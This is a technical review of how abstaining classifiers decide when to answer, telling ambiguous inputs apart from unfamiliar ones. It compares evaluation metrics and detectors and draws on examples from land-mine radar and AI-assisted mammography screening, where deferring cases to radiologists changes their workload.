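A risk-coverage curve tracks the errors among the inputs that a classifier answers. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, give the standard definitions. Let g(x) be 1 if the classifier answers input x and 0 if it abstains, and let ℓ(x) be 1 if its label for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

coverage = E[g(x)], and selective risk = E[ℓ(x) g(x)] / E[g(x)],

where E is the average over inputs. If a recogniser answers 900 recordings and gets 45 of them wrong, its selective risk is 5%. Changing the threshold traces out the curve, and the area under it (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Lower is better.

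AURC depends heavily on the few inputs the classifier is most confident about. If the classifier makes one error in 1,000 answers and that error ranks in the middle for confidence, AURC is about 0.0007. If the error ranks at the top, AURC is about 0.0075, nearly eleven times as high, because one error is a large share of the answers at low coverage. A newer measure, AUGRC, divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all inputs instead of only the answered ones. Moving the error from the middle rank to the top then only doubles the area, from 0.0005 to 0.001. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use both measures.

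Neither measure accounts for whether a classifier abstains for the right reason. Heng and Soh show that the best score for a risk-coverage curve ranks inputs by p_c(x)/p_w(x), the density of inputs that the classifier gets right divided by the density of those it gets wrong. This score therefore ranks two inputs equally if they have the same chance of error, even if one is ambiguous and the other is an unusual recording of a single species. Heng and Soh got their best results by adding a distance-based score to one computed from the raw outputs. The sum helps decide when to abstain, but it doesn't show which score caused the abstention.

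### A test with three kinds of input

A test of the diagnosis has to count outcomes separately for clear, ambiguous and unknown inputs. The table gives invented results for two detectors on 800 clear songs, 100 shared whistles and 100 nightjars. Each cell shows the number of recordings for detector A, then detector B.

| Recording | Answer | "Several" | "None" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 760, 760 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
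| Ambiguous | 10, 10 | 85, 45 | 5, 45 |
| Unknown | 10, 10 | 5, 45 | 85, 45 |

Both detectors abstain on 220 recordings, outputting "several" for 110 and "none" for the other 110. If they also name the same species when they answer, their coverage and selective risk are identical. But detector A gives the right reason for 85% of the whistles and nightjars, and detector B for 45%, the rate expected from tossing a coin each time it abstains on one of them. Someone who searches the "none" recordings for a new species finds a nightjar in 77% of detector A's and 41% of detector B's.

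AUROC can serve the same purpose if the test also compares ambiguous inputs with unknown ones. A score that is high for both whistles and nightjars may have an AUROC of 1 for separating each group from clear songs, but only 0.5 for telling the two groups apart.

The bird-call evaluation of MDD-KM doesn't provide the data for this table because the system had no "several" output. Most image collections don't either, because they contain too few ambiguous inputs. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) examined the 300 of 10,000 MNIST test digits with the highest softmax entropy and found only 18 that might be ambiguous. The others were illegible or were clear digits for which the network's uncertainty was unwarranted.

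### Making and checking ambiguous images

Weiss and colleagues call an input truly ambiguous if more than one class has a probability above zero in the real world, whatever any model predicts. Their generator, AmbiGuess, makes such images in four steps:

1. Choose two classes and train an autoencoder on their images alone. An autoencoder is a network that compresses each image, here to two numbers, and rebuilds the image from them.
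2. During training, push the compressed images of the two classes into separate clusters, for example around (−3, 0) and (3, 0). A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell compressed images from points drawn from the intended clusters, and the autoencoder learns to fool it.
3. Pick points in the gap between the clusters and turn them into images, favouring areas where a small step changes the image a lot.
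4. Convert the discriminator's outputs for the two classes into label probabilities, and keep the image if these are close enough. For test images they may differ by at most 0.25.

Training an autoencoder on only two classes at a time keeps other classes out of the space between them. In an autoencoder trained on all ten digits, the path from the 0s to the 7s might pass through the 4s. Weiss and colleagues made 20,000 training images and 10,000 test images for each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

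The images were checked by training four types of network, with and without ambiguous images in the training data. The table shows how the networks classified the ambiguous test images.

| Test images | Training images | Top class correct | Correct class in top two | Top two are the intended pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary and ambiguous | 53% | 98% | 95% |
| Digits | Ordinary only | 42% | 64% | 32% |
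| Clothing | Ordinary and ambiguous | 51% | 94% | 87% |
| Clothing | Ordinary only | 32% | 49% | 14% |

After training on both ordinary and generated images, the networks were usually uncertain between exactly the two intended classes. After training on ordinary images alone, they often predicted other classes, which suggests that the generated images are OOD for such a network as well as ambiguous. A test of ambiguity therefore needs ambiguous examples in the training data. For the bird recogniser, the training recordings of both species should include the shared whistle.

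This check doesn't show that people would hesitate over the same images, because the networks learned from images made by the same generators and labelled by the same discriminators as the test images. When Weiss and colleagues looked through 300 images from each collection, they judged only a few of the digits to be bad. One was a plain 0 with a barely visible line, which the discriminator had labelled partly a 1. Many of the clothing images overlay two items, such as a shoe and a bag, in a way no real object could match. Weiss and colleagues leave a full study with human judges to future work.

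Mukhoti and colleagues chose the ambiguous digits in Dirty-MNIST partly by their softmax entropy, which is one of the scores being tested. AmbiGuess avoids this problem. Weiss and colleagues also found that 37% of the ambiguous digits in Dirty-MNIST have unambiguous labels.

Asking many people to label each image avoids the need for a generator. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) use several such collections, including CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 labels for each of 10,000 photographs. On microscope images of mouse bone, with about 15 labels each, they tested four conformal methods that output a set of classes and aim to include the right one 90% of the time. All four met this target on average, but only 74% to 79% of the images got a set that covered at least 90% of the labels people had given them. A method can therefore meet its target on average and still fail on ambiguous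 images, although some of the disagreement between labellers may come from mistakes.

### Ambiguity and the decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary is the line where its predicted class changes. Weiss and colleagues point out that inputs near this line are not necessarily ambiguous, because ambiguity is a property of the problem rather than the model. If a birdsong recogniser's boundary is in the wrong place, clear blackbird songs may lie on it. A nightjar's song that is equally unlike both species the recogniser distinguishes can also lie on it.

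More labelled samples can correct a model's errors on clear inputs that lie between a misplaced decision boundary and the truly ambiguous region, but inputs inside that region may stay uncertain however many samples the developer adds. In a well-trained model, the boundary should run through the ambiguous region, so closeness to the boundary is a reasonable sign that a familiar input is ambiguous.

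In the four-sample example, class A has samples at 0 and 1 and class B has samples at 2 and 3, so the input at 1.5 lies on the boundary by symmetry. But neither class has a sample there, so we can't tell from the data whether people would disagree about real inputs at 1.5 or agree on one class.

### Sixteen detectors on ambiguous and OOD images

Weiss and colleagues used their images to compare 16 detectors. They trained the networks on ordinary and ambiguous images together, then measured how well each detector separated ordinary test images from four kinds of difficult ones. The table shows two AUROC values for each of four detectors, the first with digits as the familiar data and the second with clothing. Adversarial images contain small changes designed to fool the network, and foreign images come from the other collection.

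| Detector | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97, 0.92 | 0.79, 0.61 | 0.78, 0.72 | 0.79, 0.74 |
| Kernel density of the predicted class | 0.17, 0.16 | 0.78, 0.75 | 0.73, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.86 |
| Mahalanobis distance to the predicted class | 0.31, 0.32 | 0.94, 0.86 | 0.87, 0.83 | 0.98, 0.95 |
| Autoencoder error | 0.62, 0.53 | 0.95, 0.80 | 0.84, 0.77 | 1.00, 0.49 |

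Softmax entropy was best at finding ambiguous images, but Mahalanobis distance was much better at finding adversarial, corrupted and foreign ones. Kernel density, the method here most similar to a per-class kernel score, was no better than entropy on adversarial or corrupted digits. It did better than entropy on adversarial and foreign images when the familiar data were images of clothing.

The low values in the first column are a good sign for a system with two scores. An OOD detector that ignores ambiguity should score about 0.5 there. Values of 0.17 and 0.31 mean that the detectors ranked ambiguous images as *more* typical than ordinary ones, possibly because the generated images vary less. High entropy and a small distance would then point to ambiguity, while a large distance would point to an unknown input. Weiss and colleagues conclude that developers need several different detectors,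 but they did not test how well a pair of scores would sort the images into ambiguous and OOD.

They also computed the density and distance only for the predicted class. A per-class system would compute both for every class and check whether a second class also fits the input. This part of the kernel approach therefore remains untested, even on images made for the purpose.

### Weak and strong shifts

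The best detector also depends on how far the OOD inputs are from the familiar ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared scores on convolutional networks trained from scratch and on a vision transformer adapted from a pretrained model. The familiar data came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They measured each OOD collection's distance from the familiar data in CLIP's feature space in four ways, then clustered the collections into near, middle and far groups.

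For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the near OOD datasets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far ones contain scenes and textures. House numbers, the OOD inputs in the CIFAR-10 tests of DUQ and DDU, fall in the middle group. For classifiers trained on Tiny ImageNet, house numbers are the only far dataset. A good result on house numbers can therefore mean different things depending on the training data.

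Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked the methods by AURC and AUGRC and tested the differences in rank for statistical significance. Scores based on class probabilities did best at detecting misclassified familiar images on both the convolutional networks and the transformer. Under stronger shifts, geometric scores did best on the convolutional networks. These scores use an input's nearest neighbours, its distance from the decision boundaries or its match with a typical class member. On the transformer, the reconstruction error of kernel PCA and a score based on gradients remained competitive throughout. They conclude that the learned features largely determine how well detection works, so a ranking of scores on one network may not hold on another.

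This pattern supports using class probabilities to detect errors on familiar inputs and distances to detect unknown inputs. It is weaker evidence about ambiguity because a network can misclassify a clear image and the study has no separate group of ambiguous inputs.

### DUQ and DDU in the *probly* benchmark

Independent comparisons can also produce a different ranking from the one a method's inventors reported. Hofman and colleagues used *probly*, a Python package for measuring uncertainty, to test 23 methods under the same conditions. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and for ImageNet with a ResNet-50. "Answers" is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of inputs rejected, where higher is better. "Near" is the AUROC for OOD images that are similar to the familiar ones, and "far" is the AUROC for OOD images that are less similar.

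| Method | CIFAR-10: answers | Near | Far | ImageNet: answers | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DUQ | 0.992 | 0.857 | 0.902 | – | – | – |
| DDU | 0.995 | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| SNGP | 0.991 | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| Ensemble | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

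DUQ did slightly worse than an ordinary network on all three CIFAR-10 measures, although van Amersfoort and colleagues had found it better at detecting house numbers. SNGP, which replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, did worse than the ordinary network on all six measures. DDU did better than the ordinary network on every measure except the one for near-OOD images on ImageNet, where it was 0.096 behind. The credal wrapper, which turns an ensemble's predictions into a range of probabilities for each class, had the best OOD results in the table but requires running several networks.

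Hofman and colleagues also let the methods choose which samples people should label next. DUQ did well on CIFAR-10, but on tabular measurements of handwritten letters its average accuracy was 0.20, compared with 0.93 for an ordinary network given randomly chosen samples. On a synthetic dataset with five classes, DDU reached 0.69 when it chose samples by epistemic score and 0.84 when it used total uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues suggest that samples near the decision boundary are useful to label even though their uncertainty counts as aleatoric. In the Dirty-MNIST experiment, by contrast, choosing samples by low feature density had worked better than choosing by entropy, but Dirty-MNIST is an unusually bad case for entropy because most of its pool was deliberately made ambiguous.

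### Redrawing the training samples

A detector's verdict also depends on which training samples the developer happened to collect. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measure this with the bootstrap. They redraw the samples of each class 200 times with replacement, recompute the score of a fixed input each time, and take the standard deviation of the results. For a score based on the distance to the nearest class mean, this instability is approximately

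T(x) ≈ σ_u / √n_c,

where n_c is the number of samples in the nearest class and σ_u is the spread of those samples in the direction of the input. Detectors that also use the distance to the overall mean have a second term, whose share shrinks as the number of classes grows.

If σ_u is 2, then T is 0.5 with 16 samples and 0.1 with 400. If the score is 0.5 away from the threshold, then under a normal approximation a new set of samples would reverse the decision about 16% of the time with 16 samples and almost never with 400.

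The full formula, which has no fitted parameters, explained 82% to 97% of the variation in instability on four image collections. The number of samples per class matters most when classes differ in size. In a collection of skin lesions, the seven classes range from 80 to 4,693 samples. If all classes had equal spread, verdicts for the smallest class would be about 7.7 times as unstable as those for the largest. When Lee and Kang replaced the individual counts with their average, the share of variation explained fell from 92% to 28%.

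They then compared the instability with 11 common OOD scores. Nine correlated negatively with it, so decisions tended to be most reproducible for the inputs that looked strangest. This happens because far OOD inputs tend to lie in directions in which the class's own samples vary little. Only the two scores that estimate local spread correlated positively. On every dataset they tested, using a score with the wrong sign to decide when to abstain was worse than abstaining at random. A high OOD score is therefore a poor sign that the detector's decision is unstable. A stable decision can also be wrong, since a detector can make the same mistake with every set of samples.

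The formula doesn't cover kernel distances, but the four-sample example shows a similar pattern. Redrawing the two samples of class A with replacement gives both samples half the time, two copies of the sample at 0 a quarter of the time, and two copies of the sample at 1 a quarter of the time. For the unknown input at 6, d_A is 1.00 in every case. For the input at 1.5, d_A is 0.36 with the original samples but rises to 0.99 when only the sample at 0 is drawn, so class A no longer fits at a threshold of 0.5. If both classes are redrawn independently, the verdict "several" holds only 56% of the time. A finding of ambiguity depends on the samples of at least two classes, so it can be more fragile than a finding that nothing fits.

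### RAD and DuFP

Two methods from 2026 calculate a pair of scores for each input. Singh, Keane and Pakrashi (2026), in *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency*, train 25 decision trees on redrawn versions of the training data. They also create a neighbourhood of 100 points by moving from the input towards its ten nearest training samples. Every tree classifies every point, and RAD measures agreement in the resulting table in two ways:

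- **Model-space consistency** is high if the trees agree with each other on each point.
- **Feature-space consistency** is high if each tree gives the same answer throughout the neighbourhood.

Both scores are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. If only feature-space consistency is low, the trees agree on the boundary, which runs through the neighbourhood. If only model-space consistency is low, each tree is stable but the trees have learned different boundaries, so more labels might help.

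In an abstention test, Singh and colleagues rejected the inputs with the lowest pairs of scores first and measured accuracy on the rest. They call the area under the resulting accuracy curve AURC, so higher is better. Among six methods tested on 17 real datasets, RAD had the best average rank, 1.97. Self-consistency, which measures only how well the trees agree on the input itself, had 3.24, and entropy had 5.06. RAD's lead over self-consistency was not statistically significant, and results varied widely between datasets. On a dataset of heart-failure patients, RAD scored 0.90 and self-consistency 0.81, but on MNIST, self-consistency scored 0.97 and RAD 0.91.

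Both RAD scores measure disagreement, not distance from the training data. If a nightjar's ten nearest samples are all blackbirds, the trees may agree on "blackbird" throughout the neighbourhood, and RAD would then rate the prediction as robust. The experiments included no unknown classes.

DuFP comes closer to distinguishing inputs that fit several classes from inputs that fit none. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, designed it to find a network's errors early when people have time to label only some of the test inputs. It estimates a density for each class from the distance to that class's nearest samples. The ambiguity score is the estimated probability of the strongest rival class divided by that of the predicted class. The atypicality score is one divided by the density of the predicted class. DuFP takes the logarithm of each score, rescales it to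 run from 0 to 1 over the test set, and by default adds the two with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

The table applies this to three inputs in the four-sample example, using only the nearest sample of each class. It gives distance to the predicted class in place of atypicality because the two are proportional here.

| Input x | Ambiguity score | Distance to predicted class | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
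| 0.5, inside class A | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1.5, midway between A and B | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 6, far from all samples | 0.60 | 3 | 0.63 |

The two scores together identify all three cases, but the combined score shows only that the last two inputs are risky. The combined score is enough for finding errors, but a classifier that has to report why it abstained should keep the two scores separate.

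Li and colleagues measured how early the errors appeared, on a scale where a random order scores about 50 and higher is better. They used six image and text collections, each in ordinary, corrupted and adversarial versions. DuFP was best in 14 of these 18 settings and second in the other four. The gain over softmax entropy was small on ordinary CIFAR-10 images (78.8 against 77.8) and large on adversarial house numbers (65.8 against 50.3). Combining the two scores generally worked better than using either alone, and ambiguity provided most of the signal. Nearest-neighbour density beat kernel density in every setting.

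These tests also had no unknown classes. A corrupted photograph of a ship is atypical but still belongs to a known class. The results therefore show that atypicality helps to find errors, but not how well it would identify a new class.

### Wrong labels and duplicates in a document collection

All these comparisons rely on test data whose labels may be wrong. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited the most widely used benchmark for classifying documents, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories. They found that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong, with error rates ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. About 35.2% of the test pages also have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages.

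Wrong labels distort risk-coverage curves. A classifier that always gave the true category would appear to be wrong 10.5% of the time, and abstaining on more pages wouldn't lower this figure unless its confidence predicted which labels are wrong. Yet the best published model has a reported error rate of 1.2%, so it must reproduce many of the wrong labels. Mislabelled training pages also damage per-class scores, as in the earlier example of the nightjar recording labelled as class A. Here, nearly a third of the training pages labelled "letter" are mislabelled.

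Near-duplicates between the training and test sets can make OOD detection look better than it is. A test page that nearly matches a training page has a distance close to zero, so almost any distance-based detector will rank it as familiar. If a detector's AUROC is 0.80 on new pages and 1 on near-duplicates, its overall AUROC is 0.87 when about 35% of the in-distribution test pages are near-duplicates.

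Larson and Leach also tested networks on documents from other sources. Networks that use only the page image lost up to 28 percentage points of accuracy, and their ability to tell whether a page belonged to any of the 16 categories fell towards chance. Networks that use the text lost only 3 to 4 points of accuracy. The wrong labels alone can't explain this fall, because the source of the documents also changed. Another likely cause is the identification codes stamped on 92% of the pages during litigation. A classifier that used only these codes reached 69% accuracy, and documents from other sources don't carry them.

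## Abstaining classifiers in use

MDD-KM was part of a prototype for bird calls. The most similar method with a record of practical use is the possibilistic nearest-neighbour classifier (PKNN), which was compared with MDD-KM on the bird notes. PKNN comes from work on finding land mines with ground-penetrating radar. Most of the evidence on passing difficult cases to people comes from medicine, where the systems use other kinds of score.

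### The land-mine detector

Frigui and Gader (2009), in *Detection and Discrimination of Land Mines in Ground-Penetrating Radar*, describe a detector with four steps:

1. A fast prescreening program marks places where the echoes look unusual.
2. The system divides the three-dimensional echo pattern at each place into parts and counts how often edges run in each direction. These counts are the features.
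3. During training, a clustering algorithm summarises the samples as a few typical patterns, called prototypes. Each prototype gets a degree of membership in the mine class and in the false-alarm class.
4. PKNN finds the prototypes nearest to a new signal and combines their similarity to the signal with their class memberships.

Each class gets a score between 0 and 1. According to Kalantari and colleagues, each class has the same number of prototypes, so the more common class cannot outweigh the other, and clustering reduces the influence of outliers in the training data.

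The next table uses invented numbers and a simplified rule. The two nearest prototypes have memberships of 0.9 and 0.8 in the mine class, and of 0.1 and 0.2 in the false-alarm class. Each score is the average of similarity times membership.

| Signal | Similarity to the two prototypes | Mine score | False-alarm score | Mine share if the scores must sum to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar mine | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 85% |
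| Unfamiliar object | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 87% |

Ambiguity is harder to detect with these scores. If a prototype's memberships in the two classes sum to one, as fuzzy memberships usually do, a signal that perfectly matches prototypes shared evenly between the classes scores only 0.5 for each. The detector can then report that both classes fit only if its threshold for a good fit is below 0.5.

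The mine detector turns the scores into a single confidence value that separates mines from false alarms, rather than reporting such a diagnosis. If this value rises and falls with the mine score, an object unlike any training sample looks as harmless as a familiar stone, even though it could be a new type of bomb. A detector that kept both scores could flag the object for inspection.

Frigui and Gader tested the detector by cross-validation on data from four outdoor sites, covering 41,807 square metres and 1,593 mine encounters. It performed best of several strong algorithms, which they credit to the possibilistic rule. They also built it into a complete prototype system and tested it in the field.

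*Landmine classification using possibilistic K-nearest neighbors with wideband electromagnetic induction data* (Dula, 2012) extended the idea to sixteen types of mine and a false-alarm class, using a different sensor. With so many classes, not every ambiguity calls for abstention. A signal that fits two types of mine still indicates a mine, but one that fits both a mine and a false alarm needs further examination.

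### Evidence from vehicles

*Detection of land mines using fuzzy and possibilistic membership functions* (Frigui, Satyanarayana and Gader, 2003) presented a real-time detector with possibilistic scores. Later versions of the edge-counting detector ran in real time on vehicle-mounted radar, but some used PKNN and others used a support vector machine. A report that the detector ran on a vehicle therefore doesn't establish that it used PKNN.

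The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) describes an evaluation in Afghanistan of radar of this kind, mounted on the front of a Husky, a one-person armoured vehicle. An algorithm sounds an alarm when it detects a target. The operator stops with the radar over the spot and presses a button that paints the ground for the explosives team. This confirms that automatic radar alarms were used in the field, but not that PKNN produced them.

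In 2021, Kalantari and colleagues wrote that PKNN was "still operational in the field". They did not name a vehicle or user, and no later public source appears to confirm the claim.

By 2018, PKNN's inventors were also using another classifier. *A Large-Scale Multi-Institutional Evaluation of Advanced Discrimination Algorithms for Buried Threat Detection* (Malof, Reichman and colleagues, 2018) compared algorithms from several institutions for possible use in a real vehicle-mounted system. The edge-counting entry, which Frigui co-authored, used support vector machines. It was not the best at any false-alarm rate, but it performed nearly as well as the best algorithms over most of the range. An older version with PKNN could still have been in service.

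The test covered about 120,000 square metres and 4,552 encounters with buried threats. The lanes held only 659 different threats, so most encounters came from repeated passes. Encounters averaged one per 26 square metres, far more than on most roads, so a much larger share of alarms would be false in ordinary use.

The prescreening program also limits any later classifier. At the chosen setting, it passed on 4,372 of the 4,552 encounters. No abstention rule can help with the other 180, because the classifier never receives them.

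### PRAIM: unlabelled scans in routine screening

PRAIM is a study of breast-cancer screening in Germany, and CoDoC is a deferral system that its developers tested on past medical records. Neither tests kernel membership scores, but both show what happens when software answers some cases and leaves the rest to people.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report PRAIM's results for 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists normally read each set of X-ray images independently, and a conference discusses the case if either finds it suspicious. The software, Vara MG, gives each examination a score for suspiciousness and applies two thresholds:

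- It tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal.
- It marked 1.5% as highly suspicious. If a radiologist using the software judged one of these unsuspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious region and asked for a second look.
- It gave no label to the remaining 41.8%.

Radiologists still read every examination, so they made the decision whether or not the software gave a label. Unlabelled examinations had middling scores, which don't show whether an examination was ambiguous or unfamiliar. An unfamiliar image could also score low enough to be tagged "normal".

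With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests, compared with 38.3 without it, a difference that chance could explain. In the group read with the software, the safety net alert appeared for 2,233 examinations. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of these, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

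These rates depend heavily on a statistical correction, because the radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it for examinations already tagged normal and switched to another viewer for the rest, so the comparison group contained more difficult cases. Before correction, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the recall rate was higher with the software, at 44.5 compared with 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues weighted the data to balance the software's predictions and the radiologists between the groups. A placebo analysis, which should have found no effect if the correction worked, found a difference of only 0.8%, though with a wide margin of error. This supports the correction, but random assignment would provide stronger evidence.

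The software may save reading time. The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 for unlabelled ones and 99 for those in the safety net. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the "normal" examinations, reading work would have fallen by 56.7% and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software.

From the 154,891 examinations tagged normal in the software group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. Leaving these examinations unread would have spared almost all of those women an unnecessary recall but missed the 20 cancers. Any cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed would appear only later, and the study did not yet have the follow-up needed to detect them.

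Two trials help fill these gaps. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 105,934 women that measured interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading, so AI support did not lead to more missed cancers of this kind.

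In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested the more radical step of leaving low-risk examinations unread. They applied this strategy and standard double reading in parallel to the same 31,301 women, which avoids PRAIM's selection problem. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of examinations under the new strategy. The strategy found 15% more cancers, but recalls also rose by nearly 15%.

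### CoDoC: deferral on past records

PRAIM's thresholds depend on the software's rating of how suspicious an image is. CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow) instead compares the software with the clinicians who would receive the case. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) designed CoDoC to work with existing diagnostic software as it is. It needs past cases that each include the software's score z, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis.

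The system maximises λ times sensitivity plus (1 − λ) times specificity. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, specificity is the share of healthy women correctly cleared, and λ sets their relative importance. Where the software would report cancer, this means that deferring is better if

(1 − λ) · p(z, clinician clears | healthy) > λ · p(z, clinician misses | cancer).

Where the software would clear the woman, deferring is better if

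λ · p(z, clinician finds | cancer) > (1 − λ) · p(z, clinician recalls | healthy).

Suppose the past cases include 1,000 healthy women and 100 with cancer. In a narrow band of scores where the software reports cancer, clinicians correctly cleared 20 healthy women and missed one cancer. Deferring cases in this band to clinicians raises specificity by 2 percentage points and lowers sensitivity by 1. CoDoC defers if λ is 0.5, but keeps the software's result if λ is 0.75, because the weighted gain in specificity (0.25 × 2) is then smaller than the weighted loss in sensitivity (0.75 × 1).

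A narrow band may contain very few cancers, so CoDoC smooths the counts with kernel density estimation. This kernel compares the software's scores, not the images or their features, so it cannot show that an image is unfamiliar. Smoothing helped when the set of past cases was small, but with large sets, a plain search for the best thresholds gave nearly identical results.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. The table shows CoDoC's results at settings that favour specificity.

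| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human reads per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| First radiologist | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first radiologist | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

When it deferred to double reading, CoDoC sent roughly a third of cases to people and lowered the recall rate from 48 to 41 per 1,000 while finding about as many cancers. Dvijotham and colleagues also say that deferring to a single radiologist was more accurate than double reading. At the setting with 0.15 reads per case, however, sensitivity was 3.2 points lower than with double reading, which means that about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers were found.

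Deferral was less useful for tuberculosis. Dvijotham and colleagues tested five commercial programs on chest X-rays from Dhaka, Bangladesh, where the programs or radiologists decided who needed a laboratory test. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three programs, with radiologists reading one in every three or four cases. It did not improve the two strongest, and even a very flexible deferral rule fitted to the test data itself gained almost nothing. The programs were already much better than the radiologists, so their confidence scores identified few cases worth passing on.

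The records contain clinicians' judgments from when they read every image, so they don't show how the same clinicians would read a shorter list with a higher proportion of difficult cases and cancers. Google DeepMind (2023) therefore described the medical setting as hypothetical. A later study of liver scans, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025), cites CoDoC and reports that its own deferral system reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%.

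### Who receives a declined case

A deferral system needs to specify who handles each outcome. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a workflow in which Google's software replaces the second of two human readers in British screening. If the software can't process an examination, or the examination falls outside its approved use, a human second reader takes over. If the software and the first reader disagree, the case goes to arbitration.

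Another arrangement uses software alongside two human readers. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), two or three senior readers reviewed cases that only the software had flagged. They saw the region the software had marked, so they knew why they were reviewing the case.

None of these systems labels a declined case as ambiguous or unknown. The closest is the separate route for examinations the software can't process, which relies on technical checks and conditions of use rather than a score for unfamiliarity. A classifier with membership scores could similarly send cases that fit no class to someone who can check the equipment and recognise a new condition, and cases that fit several classes to a specialist, along with the names of those classes. The mammography studies did not test dividing cases this way.

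### How thresholds go out of date

Developers often choose thresholds to produce a target workload. The PRAIM developers used older German data to choose thresholds that would tag about 60% of examinations as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. The actual figures were 56.7% and 1.5%. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a review, lists a simulation with a threshold chosen to exclude about half of examinations, and another study whose threshold came from a separate development dataset.

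A threshold set with older data can work poorly on new examinations. Kelly and colleagues set a threshold for Google's software with data from 2016, then ran the software on examinations from 2023 at 12 London sites, without letting it affect care. At the two screening services involved, the software would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks, the researchers chose a stricter threshold, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

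The software still ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both the older data and the new deployment. A stable AUROC therefore doesn't show that a threshold is still suitable. If every kernel distance rises by 0.2, for example, AUROC stays the same, but a fixed threshold rejects more inputs. New equipment can have a similar effect. In the older data, the recall rate was 10.9% on a newer X-ray machine and 6.3% on an older one from the same manufacturer.

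The share of flagged or declined cases gives the quickest warning because it requires no diagnoses. At one service, the recall rate was 11.3% among the 1,358 women screened in the first period. If the expected rate had been 6.5%, as in the retrospective test, chance would rarely have moved it by more than 1.3 percentage points, so 11.3% was a clear sign of trouble. Changes in accuracy take longer to detect. Screening found only 73 cancers in 9,266 examinations, and chance alone could change such a count by about a quarter. Cancers missed at screening may take years to appear.

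Resetting the threshold can reduce the number of declined cases without fixing what made it rise. A team using membership scores should therefore inspect a sample of the newly declined cases before making the threshold more lenient. If the rise comes from a new machine, new calibration samples may be enough, but if it comes from a new class, a more lenient threshold would make the classifier mislabel those inputs.

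### When too many cases are deferred

Deferral moves work to other people, sometimes to those with the least spare time. In the simulation by Kelly and colleagues, replacing the second reader with software reduced ordinary human reads from 249,916 to 133,943. But the software disagreed with the first reader more often than the human second reader had, so arbitration reads rose 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408.

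The researchers estimated that total reading time fell by 32%, even counting each arbitration read as five ordinary reads. The extra arbitration could still cause delays, because some services allow radiographers to do ordinary reads but not arbitration. A service therefore has to check the capacity of each group separately. If a specialist panel can review 100 cases a day and receives 120, its backlog grows by 20 cases a day, however much time other readers save.

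The share of deferred cases can also change between sites. When CoDoC deferred to a single radiologist in the English data, it required 0.15 to 0.34 human reads per case, depending on the setting. It required about 0.5 on an unfamiliar US population, with the same diagnostic software and a deferral rule refitted to local cases. The software was less accurate there, so deferring more cases was appropriate, but a clinic that planned its staffing from the English figures would have had too few readers.

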